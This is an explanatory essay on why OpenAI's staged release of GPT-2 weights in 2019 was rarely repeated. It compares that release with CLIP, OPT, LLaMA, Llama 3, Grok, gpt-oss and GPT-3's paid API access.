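# Why staged release of model weights was not repeated after GPT-2

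## What OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generates text, in February 2019. It had built the model in four sizes and thought the larger ones too risky to release immediately. It published the smallest version first and the other three over the next nine months, watching for misuse between releases. OpenAI called this staged release and hoped other developers would adopt it.

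Since GPT-2, hardly any developers have released model weights in stages. Most have either published the weights all at once or kept them on their own servers and offered remote access. People have proposed five explanations. OpenAI itself switched to paid remote access in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Outsiders replicated GPT-2 within months. Rival developers released comparable models without waiting. Many researchers saw the caution as a publicity stunt. Nobody observed the misuse that OpenAI had feared. Weighing these explanations requires knowing what OpenAI did and what staged release needed in order to work.

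### What it means to publish a model

A language model like GPT-2 estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. A program can produce an article by picking one of the likelier words, adding it to the text and repeating the step a few hundred times. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI described training it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The results were striking for the time but unreliable. About half the attempts gave reasonable prose on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

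A model stores what it has learned from its training text in its weights, also called parameters. These are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the model's predictions. A model's size is usually measured by how many weights it has. Training is costly, and anyone who has the weights can skip it. A person with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without its maker knowing. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on text of their choice. In the same post, OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write new reviews with a chosen star rating.

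An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The main alternative is an API (application programming interface), through which users send requests to a model running on its maker's computers and get back only the answers. Solaiman (2023) writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the maker can track what API users do, limit how fast they send requests and cut off their access, but that with downloadable weights, misuse is hard to trace and users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters.

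Publishing weights is also permanent. A developer can take the file off its website, but other people keep the copies they have downloaded. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat this as a defining risk of open-weight models, noting that nobody can recall the models and that fine-tuning can remove their safeguards. OpenAI likewise warned in the *gpt-oss model card*, which covers its open-weight models of August 2025, that after release it could neither add protections nor withdraw access from a determined attacker.

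Because a developer cannot withdraw model weights once they are published, in a staged release it publishes the weakest version first and uses what it learns from each release to decide about the next. Staged release differs from two similar practices. In staged access, a company gradually lets more people use a model on its servers but does not release the weights. In a gated release, the developer releases the weights, but only to applicants it approves.

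### The four steps

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector of GPT-2's writing |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models privately |
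| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The early documents give different parameter counts for the same models. They call the two smallest 117M and 345M, and the May update lists the third as 762M. According to a note in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository, the original counts were wrong.

OpenAI released the models in order of size because size was its best available proxy for danger. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that larger models tend to produce coherent text more reliably, and that the company worried about what people might do with it. Partners at Cornell University tested the assumption about size by asking people to rate the credibility of the models' output. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter model scored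 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. It cited the small last increase as one reason for releasing the full model.

Cornell's researchers got their result by testing text from the largest version while OpenAI was still withholding it, not by watching the public use a smaller model. From May onwards, alongside the public releases, OpenAI shared models privately with four institutions: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners received a model under a legal agreement, some used the larger models through a secure interface, and some may have had both. Under the template agreement in the appendix to Solaiman and colleagues' report, the partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report on its research every four weeks, and had to show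 OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. So OpenAI could have learned part of what it learned in 2019 from a gated release alone.

In February, OpenAI announced only that it was withholding the full model, called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not set out a four-step schedule. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update to the February post, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". It said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models' properties, discuss their implications for society, and evaluate the effects of release after each stage. This last purpose distinguishes staged release from simple delay, because a developer that releases nothing while it waits has no effects to evaluate.

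In its May update, OpenAI also listed the factors behind its decision to release the second model. It had considered how easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size and how much human help that took. It had also considered how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar, what uses it could observe, what experts inferred about uses it could not observe, and how much demand there was for the models for good purposes. It admitted it was unsure about some of these factors. It also judged that many others could already train an equally capable model, which made the second release fairly low-risk.

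### Why OpenAI did it

In February, OpenAI said it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People had been producing all of these by hand for years, but OpenAI worried that language models would lower the cost. A propaganda campaign needs writers, and a program that writes passable paragraphs on demand makes the campaign cheaper to run and easier to enlarge.

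The delay was meant to allow time to respond to that danger. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes three uses for the time: testing for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society get used to such models. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the public needed to learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

A doctoral researcher later interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision, gave them pseudonyms, and recorded a second motive that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. Cameron, a senior member of the company, described withholding the model as partly symbolic, a chance to break with the field's habit of publishing everything. Cameron argued that if researchers did not begin to change their publication norms while the matter still looked like a joke, they would not be ready when it became serious some five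 years later. Robin, who worked on OpenAI's policy team, agreed that the decision was somewhat symbolic. But Cameron also recalled real alarm as the model improved during training, with colleagues urging the company not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018.

The public record from the day of the announcement supports later explanations of the decision as far-sighted, which might otherwise be put down to hindsight. OpenAI wrote in February that it was not sure the decision was right, but that the AI community would eventually have to deal with publication norms. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had argued for years over how to publish work that others might misuse. It also quoted its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

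The two motives call for different tests of success. Staging the release to protect the public was worthwhile only if GPT-2 was dangerous, so a harmless model would make the effort look silly. For a rehearsal, a harmless model was close to ideal because mistakes would do little harm. Many people in AI policy saw the release as a rehearsal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that they largely welcomed the attempt to start building norms, even if this particular work was not especially risky, while many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was creating hype. The success of the rehearsal also depended on what other developers did next.

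### What staging needs in order to work

Staged release can work only if the developer has a head start, can observe how people use each version before publishing the next, and is prepared to stop if it dislikes what it sees. OpenAI partly met each condition.

The head start matters because withholding a model achieves little once someone else has published its equal. Outsiders can replicate a model by training their own of about the same ability. The replication lag is the time from a model's announcement to the first freely downloadable equivalent, and the whole release schedule has to fit inside it. OpenAI knew this from the start, writing in February that some researchers had the technical ability to reproduce its results and that its strategy would only limit how many could do so at first. Even before the announcement, it had worried that others would overtake it. In January 2019, Google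 researchers had named generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related system of their own, and Cameron recalled that this pushed OpenAI to speak up while it could still frame the discussion.

How long a head start needs to be depends on the research that has to happen in the meantime. Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, later estimated that substantial work on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. OpenAI's releases were roughly three months apart. OpenAI also had little information about how long its head start would last. Before announcing GPT-2, it did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and during 2019 it was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size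 model.

Observation was harder still because OpenAI, unlike the operator of an API, had no record of what people typed into GPT-2 on their own machines. Solaiman and colleagues describe how OpenAI instead monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and consulted security experts and policymakers. They sorted possible abusers into three groups: people with little skill and few resources, people who could program well enough to build a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded professionals such as state-backed hackers. The monitoring worked best on the first two groups, who tend to discuss their plans in public, unlike the professionals. OpenAI conceded that it could not devote significant resources to countering the professionals. It found some talk of misuse and no sign of anyone carrying it out, but this is much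 stronger evidence about the first two groups than about the professionals, who were the most able to do damage.

Even with better monitoring, a developer can learn about a stronger model by watching a weaker one only if the danger grows gradually with size. If a model becomes useful to a propagandist only above some level of quality, every version below that level will look safe, and a few months without misuse will be little guide to the risk of releasing the next version. The Cornell scores suggest that GPT-2's persuasiveness rose fairly smoothly over the three sizes tested, but this may not hold for other models or other kinds of harm.

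OpenAI said in August that it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. It never had to act on that condition, and it did not say how much misuse, or what kind, would change the plan. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had found it hard to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and called for principled frameworks for doing so. Without a threshold set in advance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer released a model because it found nothing alarming or would have released it anyway.

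Stopping a staged release also achieves less as others catch up. By November, Solaiman and colleagues were writing that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it whether or not the company released the remaining weights. Stopping then would have done little more than keep OpenAI's own copy out of circulation.

OpenAI completed its staged release even though others had published larger language models since August, which left only a weak safety case for holding back the 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI said it kept to the plan to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would be useful to the developers of future powerful models.

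## Later releases that came close

Whether any developer followed GPT-2's example depends on what counts as staged release. The term has become looser since 2019, and people in AI policy now often use it for any cautious launch, including staged access to a model that stays on a company's servers.

A later release repeated what OpenAI did with GPT-2 if it met four conditions:

- The developer published several versions of a model, each more capable than the last.
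- It already had the stronger versions and held them back because it worried about harm.
- Anyone could eventually download the weights of the strongest version.
- Whether and when it took the next step depended on what it observed after the previous one.

GPT-2 only just meets the condition about observation, because OpenAI never said how much misuse would change its plans. Later releases should be judged just as leniently. The table applies the conditions to the later releases that came closest to meeting them. CLIP matches images with text, Stable Diffusion generates images, and the others are language models.

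| Release | Rising ability | Held back over risk | Strongest version public | Next step depended on observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| CLIP (OpenAI, 2021–22) | Yes | Probably | Yes | In principle |
| OPT (Meta, 2022) | Yes | Largest size only | No, on request | No |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, 2022) | No, one model | Partly | Yes | Partly |
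| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | No, four sizes at once | Yes | Only through a leak | No |
| Grok (xAI, 2024–25) | Yes | No | Older models only | No |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | No, two sizes at once | Yes, briefly | Yes | No, OpenAI ran tests instead |

### OpenAI's second staged release

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet, adjusting both until an image and its own caption produced similar lists and mismatched pairs did not. The trained model can sort pictures into categories that nobody chose in advance. To find out whether a photo shows a dog or a cat, a user supplies the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and sees which one produces a list closer to the photo's.

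OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, and the first CLIP paper covered the whole family of models, including the largest. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models that month. Releasing the rest took another fifteen months, longer than the entire GPT-2 release.

| Date | Models published | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50 and ViT-B/32 | 102 million and 151 million |
| March 2021 | RN101 and RN50x4 | 120 million and 178 million |
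| July 2021 | RN50x16 and ViT-B/16 | 291 million and 150 million |
| January 2022 | RN50x64 and ViT-L/14 | 623 million and 428 million |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 428 million |

The names refer to two designs of image network, the older ResNet (RN) and the newer vision transformer (ViT). Parameter count is a poor guide to these models' ability. ViT-B/16 is no bigger than ViT-B/32, but it picks up finer detail because it cuts each image into smaller squares. Scores on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, are a better guide. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) lists 62% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 69% for ViT-B/16 and 75.4% for ViT-L/14, and OpenAI published the three models in that order.

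The dates alone do not show that OpenAI was being cautious, since companies publish things in batches for many ordinary reasons. The best evidence about its motive is *Multimodal neurons*, the OpenAI post that accompanied the second batch of weights in March 2021. *Multimodal neurons* described individual units in RN50x4 that respond to one idea in several forms. One unit responded to a photo of a spider, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. More troublingly, another linked the Middle East with terrorism, and a third responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. OpenAI's researchers also found that they could often fool the model with a handwritten label stuck on an object.

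After discussing these biases, OpenAI wrote that it was "still determining if and how we would release large versions of CLIP". It hoped that outsiders' work on the versions already public would "inform our own decision-making". This is very close to how it had defined staged release for GPT-2. The Decoder's news report on the findings, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, covered the decision under the heading "OpenAI holds back CLIP for now".

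OpenAI's other documents on CLIP show what it was worried about. Its *Model Card* for CLIP, a fact sheet for prospective users, put every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. It ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performed. OpenAI had tested CLIP by having it classify photographs of people from the FairFace dataset, using categories that included crime-related labels and animals. The errors differed significantly by race and gender, and the differences shifted when the researchers changed the list of categories. This makes the harm hard to test for in advance, because each user of CLIP writes their own list.

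In August 2021 OpenAI went further with *Evaluating CLIP*, a study of the model's biases and its usefulness for surveillance, including how well it could recognise celebrities. The researchers tested RN50x64 and ViT-L/14, which were not public until the following January. As with Cornell's credibility ratings for GPT-2, some of the most direct evidence about the large models came from people who had access to them before their public release.

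The weakest part of the case for calling CLIP a staged release is the link between monitoring the released models and releasing more. *Evaluating CLIP* did not set out a release schedule, and OpenAI seems never to have explained what it learned between steps or why it was ready to go ahead in July 2021 or January 2022. Nor did OpenAI say that it was holding the large models back because they were dangerous. That is an inference from where the remark appears in the March post and from the word "if", which suggests that OpenAI was unsure whether to publish them at all. A delay just to tidy up code would not explain that doubt. Commercial value could also have made OpenAI hesitate, but it was not selling access to CLIP.

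OpenAI released the larger CLIP models "in stages leading up to April 2022", according to The Decoder's *New CLIP model aims to make Stable Diffusion even better*, while outsiders worked on reproducing them. The most successful group was LAION, a non-profit that assembles open datasets. LAION needed billions of images with captions that matched them. Beaumont, who trained some of its models, writes that it filtered the images it had collected from the web using ViT-B/32, the first model OpenAI had released. A weak model published early can therefore help outsiders build a strong one, a drawback of staging that OpenAI had not had to consider with GPT-2.

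*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann et al., 2022) reports reproductions of CLIP in three of OpenAI's sizes, trained on 128 to 400 Nvidia A100 processors on a German supercomputer. The first copy of ViT-L/14 scored 72% on ImageNet, about three points below the original. A later copy, trained on more data, matched the original at 75.3%. In September 2022 LAION published a larger model, ViT-H/14, that reached 78.0%. OpenAI had finished its staged release of CLIP five months earlier. It seems to have kept its lead over the open copies throughout that release, so CLIP met the need for a head start rather better than GPT-2 had.

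The uses people found for CLIP also suggest that it is worth watching what people do with released models. OpenAI had warned about surveillance and biased labelling, but in 2021 hobbyists were already using the small CLIP models to steer image generators, which was a fair hint of what was coming. OpenAI held back the ViT-L/14 weights for a year. Seven months after it published them, the text half of the model was part of Stable Diffusion, a hugely popular image generator, where it interprets users' prompts. A laboratory test for bias would not have revealed this use, which people outside OpenAI found by experimenting with the weights.

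### Releases to researchers first

Meta released its OPT language models in steps, but nothing suggests that it was watching the smaller models to decide whether to release a larger one. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, roughly matching the GPT-3 family in size and performance. In May 2022 Meta published seven of them, up to 30 billion parameters, for anyone to download. A 66-billion-parameter model followed, as Meta had said in advance it would. An update to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) puts its arrival on 23 May, while Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* reports it in a note dated 23 June. The wait was short on either date.

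People had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter model, which Meta offered for non-commercial use to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Meta turned away military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data, according to *GPT-Free*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. AI Business' *Meta AI releases vast language model to expand access to innovation* quotes Meta as saying the restrictive licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

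OPT therefore resembles GPT-2 as it stood in August 2019, with the smaller models public and the largest available only to approved partners. Unlike OpenAI, however, Meta set no condition for making the largest model public. Its main argument was also the opposite of OpenAI's. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* complained that a few rich laboratories had full access to large models while everyone else had at best a paid API, which held back work on bias and toxicity. On that view, keeping the weights from researchers is a safety problem, and a long delay between versions would make it worse.

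In February 2023 Meta was stricter with its next family, LLaMA. Researchers had to apply for access to all four sizes, which ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta again said that it wanted to prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and from then on anyone could get them. OpenAI had picked its few GPT-2 partners itself, whereas Meta was taking applications from researchers everywhere, and a leak by any one recipient was enough to make the weights public. With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta let almost anyone who accepted the licence download the weights.

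Some gated downloads now do little more than record users' agreement to terms. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of models that a Swiss team released through a gate that registers each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send out updates. The team also published the major intermediate versions saved during training, for people who want to study how the models developed. These weaker versions are available alongside the finished models, but they were not released first as a precaution.

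Stable Diffusion's release came closer to GPT-2's in one respect, because Stability AI, the company that led it, observed people using the model before releasing the weights to everyone and acted on what it saw. Stability AI gave the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August. In between, it ran a public test of the model on its own servers. It said it used what it learned from the test to prepare a safe release, and it shipped the model with a filter meant to catch unwanted images. But it released a single model to successively larger groups, so the first group already had everything the last would get. Twelve days is also very short compared with Solaiman's estimate of how long research on a model's social effects takes.

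### Waiting for other reasons

Some developers have published a weak model and then a strong one without being worried about either. In April 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and said that a much larger model was coming. In July it released that model, with 405 billion parameters, as part of Llama 3.1. The schedule looked much like OpenAI's for GPT-2, but in April Meta was still training the large model and had nothing finished to withhold. Before publishing the large model, Meta tested whether it helped volunteers plan cyberattacks or attacks with chemical and biological weapons, and reported no significant benefit over what they could do without it. There is no sign that Meta's decision to publish it depended on what people had done with the small ones.

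Elon Musk's company xAI has published model weights long after it began offering access to the models. It put its chatbot Grok on the social network X in November 2023 and released the weights of the underlying model, Grok-1, in March 2024, shortly after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission of openness. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, when it was already selling Grok 4. Musk's stated approach was to open an old model once its successor was established. This is a commercial rule, since a company loses few sales by giving away a model it has already replaced and can keep its best one to itself.

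Publishing weights after a period of remote access could still give a developer much better information than OpenAI got from searching forums in 2019. A company that has run a model on its own servers for a year has a record of what users asked it to do. That record has gaps, since people who want to fine-tune a model for something harmful may wait for the weights. But if the company used the record to decide whether to publish them, the release would meet the condition about observation more fully than GPT-2's did. xAI has not indicated that it used its record this way.

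The Chinese developers that published many of the strongest open weights in 2025 mostly did not wait even that long. DeepSeek let people try an unfinished version of its reasoning model on its website in November 2024, then published the weights of the finished model, R1, in January 2025, on the same day that it opened the API. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 together with API access. Alibaba published the weights of most of its Qwen models that year but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. OpenAI had also held back its strongest model when it first released GPT-2, but Alibaba did so to have something to sell, and customers have no later release of the weights to expect.

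### Tests in place of watching

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both models, with about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, on the same day, although it had already staged two releases and could easily have published the smaller model first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release twice that summer. He first said that the researchers had found something unexpected that was worth waiting for, and later that the company needed to run more safety tests.

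While preparing to release gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, because they reasoned that a determined attacker would do the same. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety rules. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier of what open models could do by much.

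This procedure avoids several of the problems that OpenAI had with GPT-2. It measures the strong model itself, so nobody has to assume that danger grows smoothly with model size. OpenAI had also written down the threshold beforehand, which it never did in 2019. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A developer can finish such a study in weeks, before releasing any weights.

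Laboratory tests cover only the dangers researchers have thought of. OpenAI studied CLIP carefully for bias and surveillance while hobbyists were finding out that it could guide an image generator. Watching how the public used the smaller gpt-oss model for a few months might have revealed something that a test for biological weapons would miss, such as a new kind of fraud, although GPT-2 showed how easily a developer can miss what competent people do in private. OpenAI evidently thought the laboratory tests were enough.

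### What remains to be explained

OpenAI repeated staged release with CLIP, completing that release in April 2022. Since then, developers have used parts of the practice, such as screening applicants, giving researchers early access, publishing older models after newer ones, and delaying releases for testing. But no major developer appears to have since published a weaker model while holding back a stronger one that was ready, and waited to see how the public used the weaker model before deciding whether to release the stronger one.

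It is unclear why other developers never adopted that combination, and why OpenAI used it for CLIP while keeping GPT-3 on its own servers. The CLIP release weakens some explanations. For example, OpenAI used the method again soon after GPT-2, though with much less publicity, which would be odd if ridicule over GPT-2 had put the company off it. A good explanation has to identify a factor that mattered much more for releasing language models than for releasing a model that matches pictures with captions.

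## The move to paid remote access with GPT-3

OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 as a remote service for seven months when it published the first CLIP weights in January 2021. GPT-3 worked much like GPT-2, but its largest version had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights of any version, and customers could use the model only through an API.

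The simplest explanation for the end of staged release is that OpenAI, which invented it, found something better. On this view, an API more reliably achieved what OpenAI had wanted from staging GPT-2 and also brought in money, so OpenAI had no reason to go back. The claim about reliability is largely true, but it is harder to establish that OpenAI chose an API for that reason.

### OpenAI's case for an API

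OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020. In the accompanying questions and answers, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, many of the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas a small business could afford to send requests to an API. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI wrote that it was hard to predict how people would use its models, and that it "feels inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish something it could not take back.

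OpenAI also explained how the API fitted with what it had said about GPT-2. It said the API let it better prevent malicious use by restricting access to customers and uses it had approved. By September 2020 it required every application to pass a review before going live. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. They were most suspicious of applications that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked. OpenAI said it would cut off customers for harassment, deception, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), a list similar to the abuses that had led it to withhold GPT-2.

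OpenAI still released GPT-3 in stages, but the stages widened who could use the API, and the first customers could already use the largest model. The API opened as a private test for selected customers, free for the first two months according to VentureBeat. Companies such as Reddit and Quizlet had tried it beforehand, as had researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's four partners on GPT-2. OpenAI began letting anyone in a supported country sign up without waiting for approval in November 2021, seventeen months after the launch and nearly twice as long as the whole GPT-2 release took.

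### From research tool to product

Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee who had described withholding GPT-2 as partly symbolic, told the same doctoral researcher that the API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff. Researchers had noticed that they learned more about their big models when more colleagues played with them, so they wanted a proper service for doing it. The API did not start out as a safety measure or a business.

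Cameron said people quickly realised that the tool might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and showing that it could do so would help its relationship with Microsoft.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI had started as a non-profit, but by then it had a commercial arm that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. VentureBeat reports that part of the investment went into a supercomputer on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and gives an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3. Donations could not have funded that level of spending for long.

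In September 2020, OpenAI announced in *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (2020) that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services. It promised that nothing would change for users of the API, which had by then attracted tens of thousands of applications. The doctoral researcher's account treats Microsoft as the only organisation outside OpenAI that had the model itself, rather than access through the API. OpenAI's template agreement had barred its GPT-2 partners from commercial use, but Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, got a copy of GPT-3 for that purpose.

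### What each method lets a developer see, limit and undo

| | Staged release of weights | API |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Public discussion, and whatever partners report | What users send and receive, and what customers say they plan to build |
| What it can limit | Which sizes of the model are public | Who uses the model, for what and how much |
| What it can undo | Nothing it has already published | Any customer's access, and any use it has permitted |
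| What outside researchers can do | Run, alter and take apart the published models | Test the strongest model from outside |

A developer can see far more of how a model is used when the model runs on its own machines. In 2019 OpenAI was reading forums for hints of possible GPT-2 misuse. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day on OpenAI's machines. Nobody could read that much text, so OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort text into types, to look for particular abuses. One picked out political content so that OpenAI could check whether anyone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election.

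Monitoring helped OpenAI catch misuse it had not anticipated. In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, an online text adventure in which GPT-3 continued the player's story, were using it to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Robin, the member of OpenAI's policy team, said that the company had been ahead on monitoring political content but that this case had somewhat surprised it. If the players had been running downloaded weights, OpenAI would have found out only if they talked about it.

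Still, an API shows a developer what a model writes, but not what people do with the writing. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts. He had no access, so a PhD student ran his prompts for him. Porr posted about one a day for two weeks, hardly editing them, and passed them off as written by a person. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. He stopped because he had made his point, and OpenAI had not intervened. A developer can't tell from the text of a self-help post that the user is going to lie about where it came from, and the same would be true of a great deal of propaganda.

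An API also gives the developer much finer control. A small GPT-2 was worse than a large one at everything, so withholding the large one limited poetry as well as propaganda. An API operator can let people use its best model for poetry and forbid them to use it for propaganda. OpenAI developed very detailed rules for GPT-3, in which it classed uses such as sorting tweets by political sentiment, writing articles to climb search rankings, and medical diagnosis as risky. GPT-2 could probably have done some of these, but OpenAI had not included them when it discussed that model's risks, perhaps because a long list of risks is of little use to a company that can only choose whether to publish a model.

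Developers who publish weights have found it very difficult to make such distinctions. Microsoft tried with DialoGPT, a chatbot modelled on GPT-2. Worried that the chatbot would say offensive things, Microsoft published it without the code that people needed to get replies. People could not use the chatbot unless they found or wrote a substitute for that code, and those who did had the complete chatbot, including its offensive replies.

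Because an API operator can undo its decisions, it can offer a strong model straight away instead of starting with a weak one, then watch how people use it and tighten the rules if something goes wrong. Altman told a panel in 2021 that safe deployment had to be iterative and needed "the ability to pull it back".

Withdrawing access, however, can hurt customers who built businesses on a permitted use before OpenAI discovered it was harmful, and it also costs OpenAI income. In the AI Dungeon case, OpenAI asked for a filter and let the game continue. OpenAI also had to stop customers from using GPT-3's answers to train copies of it. By default, the API showed only the model's five most likely choices for the next piece of text, and customers had to apply to raise their usage quotas.

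The effects on outside researchers were more mixed. OpenAI could let academics study GPT-3 without trusting them to keep a copy safe, and Cameron soon counted more than 15 universities on its academic programme, compared with four partner institutions for GPT-2. People outside OpenAI used the API to measure how truthful GPT-3 was, how well it did school mathematics and how strongly it associated Muslims with violence. Users also got much better code from it than OpenAI's staff had, because they wrote better prompts.

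Researchers could not look inside GPT-3 while it worked, change its weights as they liked or inspect its training text. The organisers of BigScience, a project to train a large open model, complained that many questions about bias and capabilities were impossible to answer without such access. Robin thought the loss was smaller than it looked, because researchers studying how models work internally could still learn plenty from small public ones. Researchers also had to wait for access. In September 2020 OpenAI said that tens of thousands of people had applied to the academic programme and that it was starting with very few. With GPT-2, after a nine-month wait, anyone could do whatever research they wanted on the full model without asking.

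An API is clearly better than publishing the weights for preventing misuse, and it gives regulators a company to deal with when something goes wrong. It is worse for independent science, though still better than keeping a model entirely private. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release mainly to prevent misuse, so the API was an improvement from OpenAI's point of view.

### Why GPT-3 suited an API

Researchers would have been much less willing to accept an API for GPT-2, because the full model fitted on a single graphics processor and they could reasonably have asked for the weights instead. VentureBeat puts GPT-3's memory requirement at more than 350 gigabytes, several times what any single processor of the time could hold. A university would have needed a cluster of machines to run it and someone who knew how to split a model across them, which Cameron called a very rare skill.

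People who wanted GPT-3 to be public also found that large models were hard to run. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, was trying to build an open equivalent. When it published a model with 2.7 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's size, users constantly complained that they could not run it. Connor Leahy, one of the group's leaders, estimated that the hardware for a full GPT-3 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed that an API was in some ways more open than a download, because people could use it.

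GPT-3's users also had less reason to want the weights. Robin recalled that getting interesting behaviour out of GPT-2 had often meant fine-tuning it, which in practice people did on their own copy. GPT-3 could do many tasks from the prompt alone. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, it would often supply the French. OpenAI described this as programming the model by showing it examples, and anyone could do it through a text box. When customers needed fine-tuning, OpenAI could run it on its own servers, and it was selling that service by the end of 2021.

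All this explains why so many people were content with an API, but not fully why OpenAI published none of the weights. GPT-3 was a family of eight models, and the smallest had 125 million parameters, about the same as the first GPT-2 model that OpenAI released. The small models would have run on ordinary hardware. Several were no bigger than the full GPT-2, which anyone could already download, so publishing them would hardly have helped a propagandist. OpenAI could have started a second staged release with these and kept the largest behind the API, much as Meta later restricted only the largest OPT model. Of OpenAI's three reasons, only revenue applies to the small models, and only weakly, since they were worth much less to customers. OpenAI may have seen no point in publishing them.

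### Safety or revenue

Robin saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". This view has considerable merit. OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 charter, before Microsoft invested, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Its rules for GPT-3 also excluded whole categories of paying customers and made others wait for a review, which Robin said was rare among companies selling access through an API. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have been less strict, although one that cared about its reputation might have done much the same.

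Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the GPT-2 release, also argued that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons along the way was entirely consistent with how the company worked later. In March 2025, after OpenAI had presented its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outlook it had since left behind, he accused the company of rewriting its safety history, as Fortune (2025) reported.

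This is good evidence of how people working on policy understood the API, and they did a lot to shape its rules. It is weaker evidence of why the company launched the API. In Cameron's account, colleagues noticed that a research tool might sell, and safety played no part in the original idea. OpenAI itself listed revenue first among its reasons.

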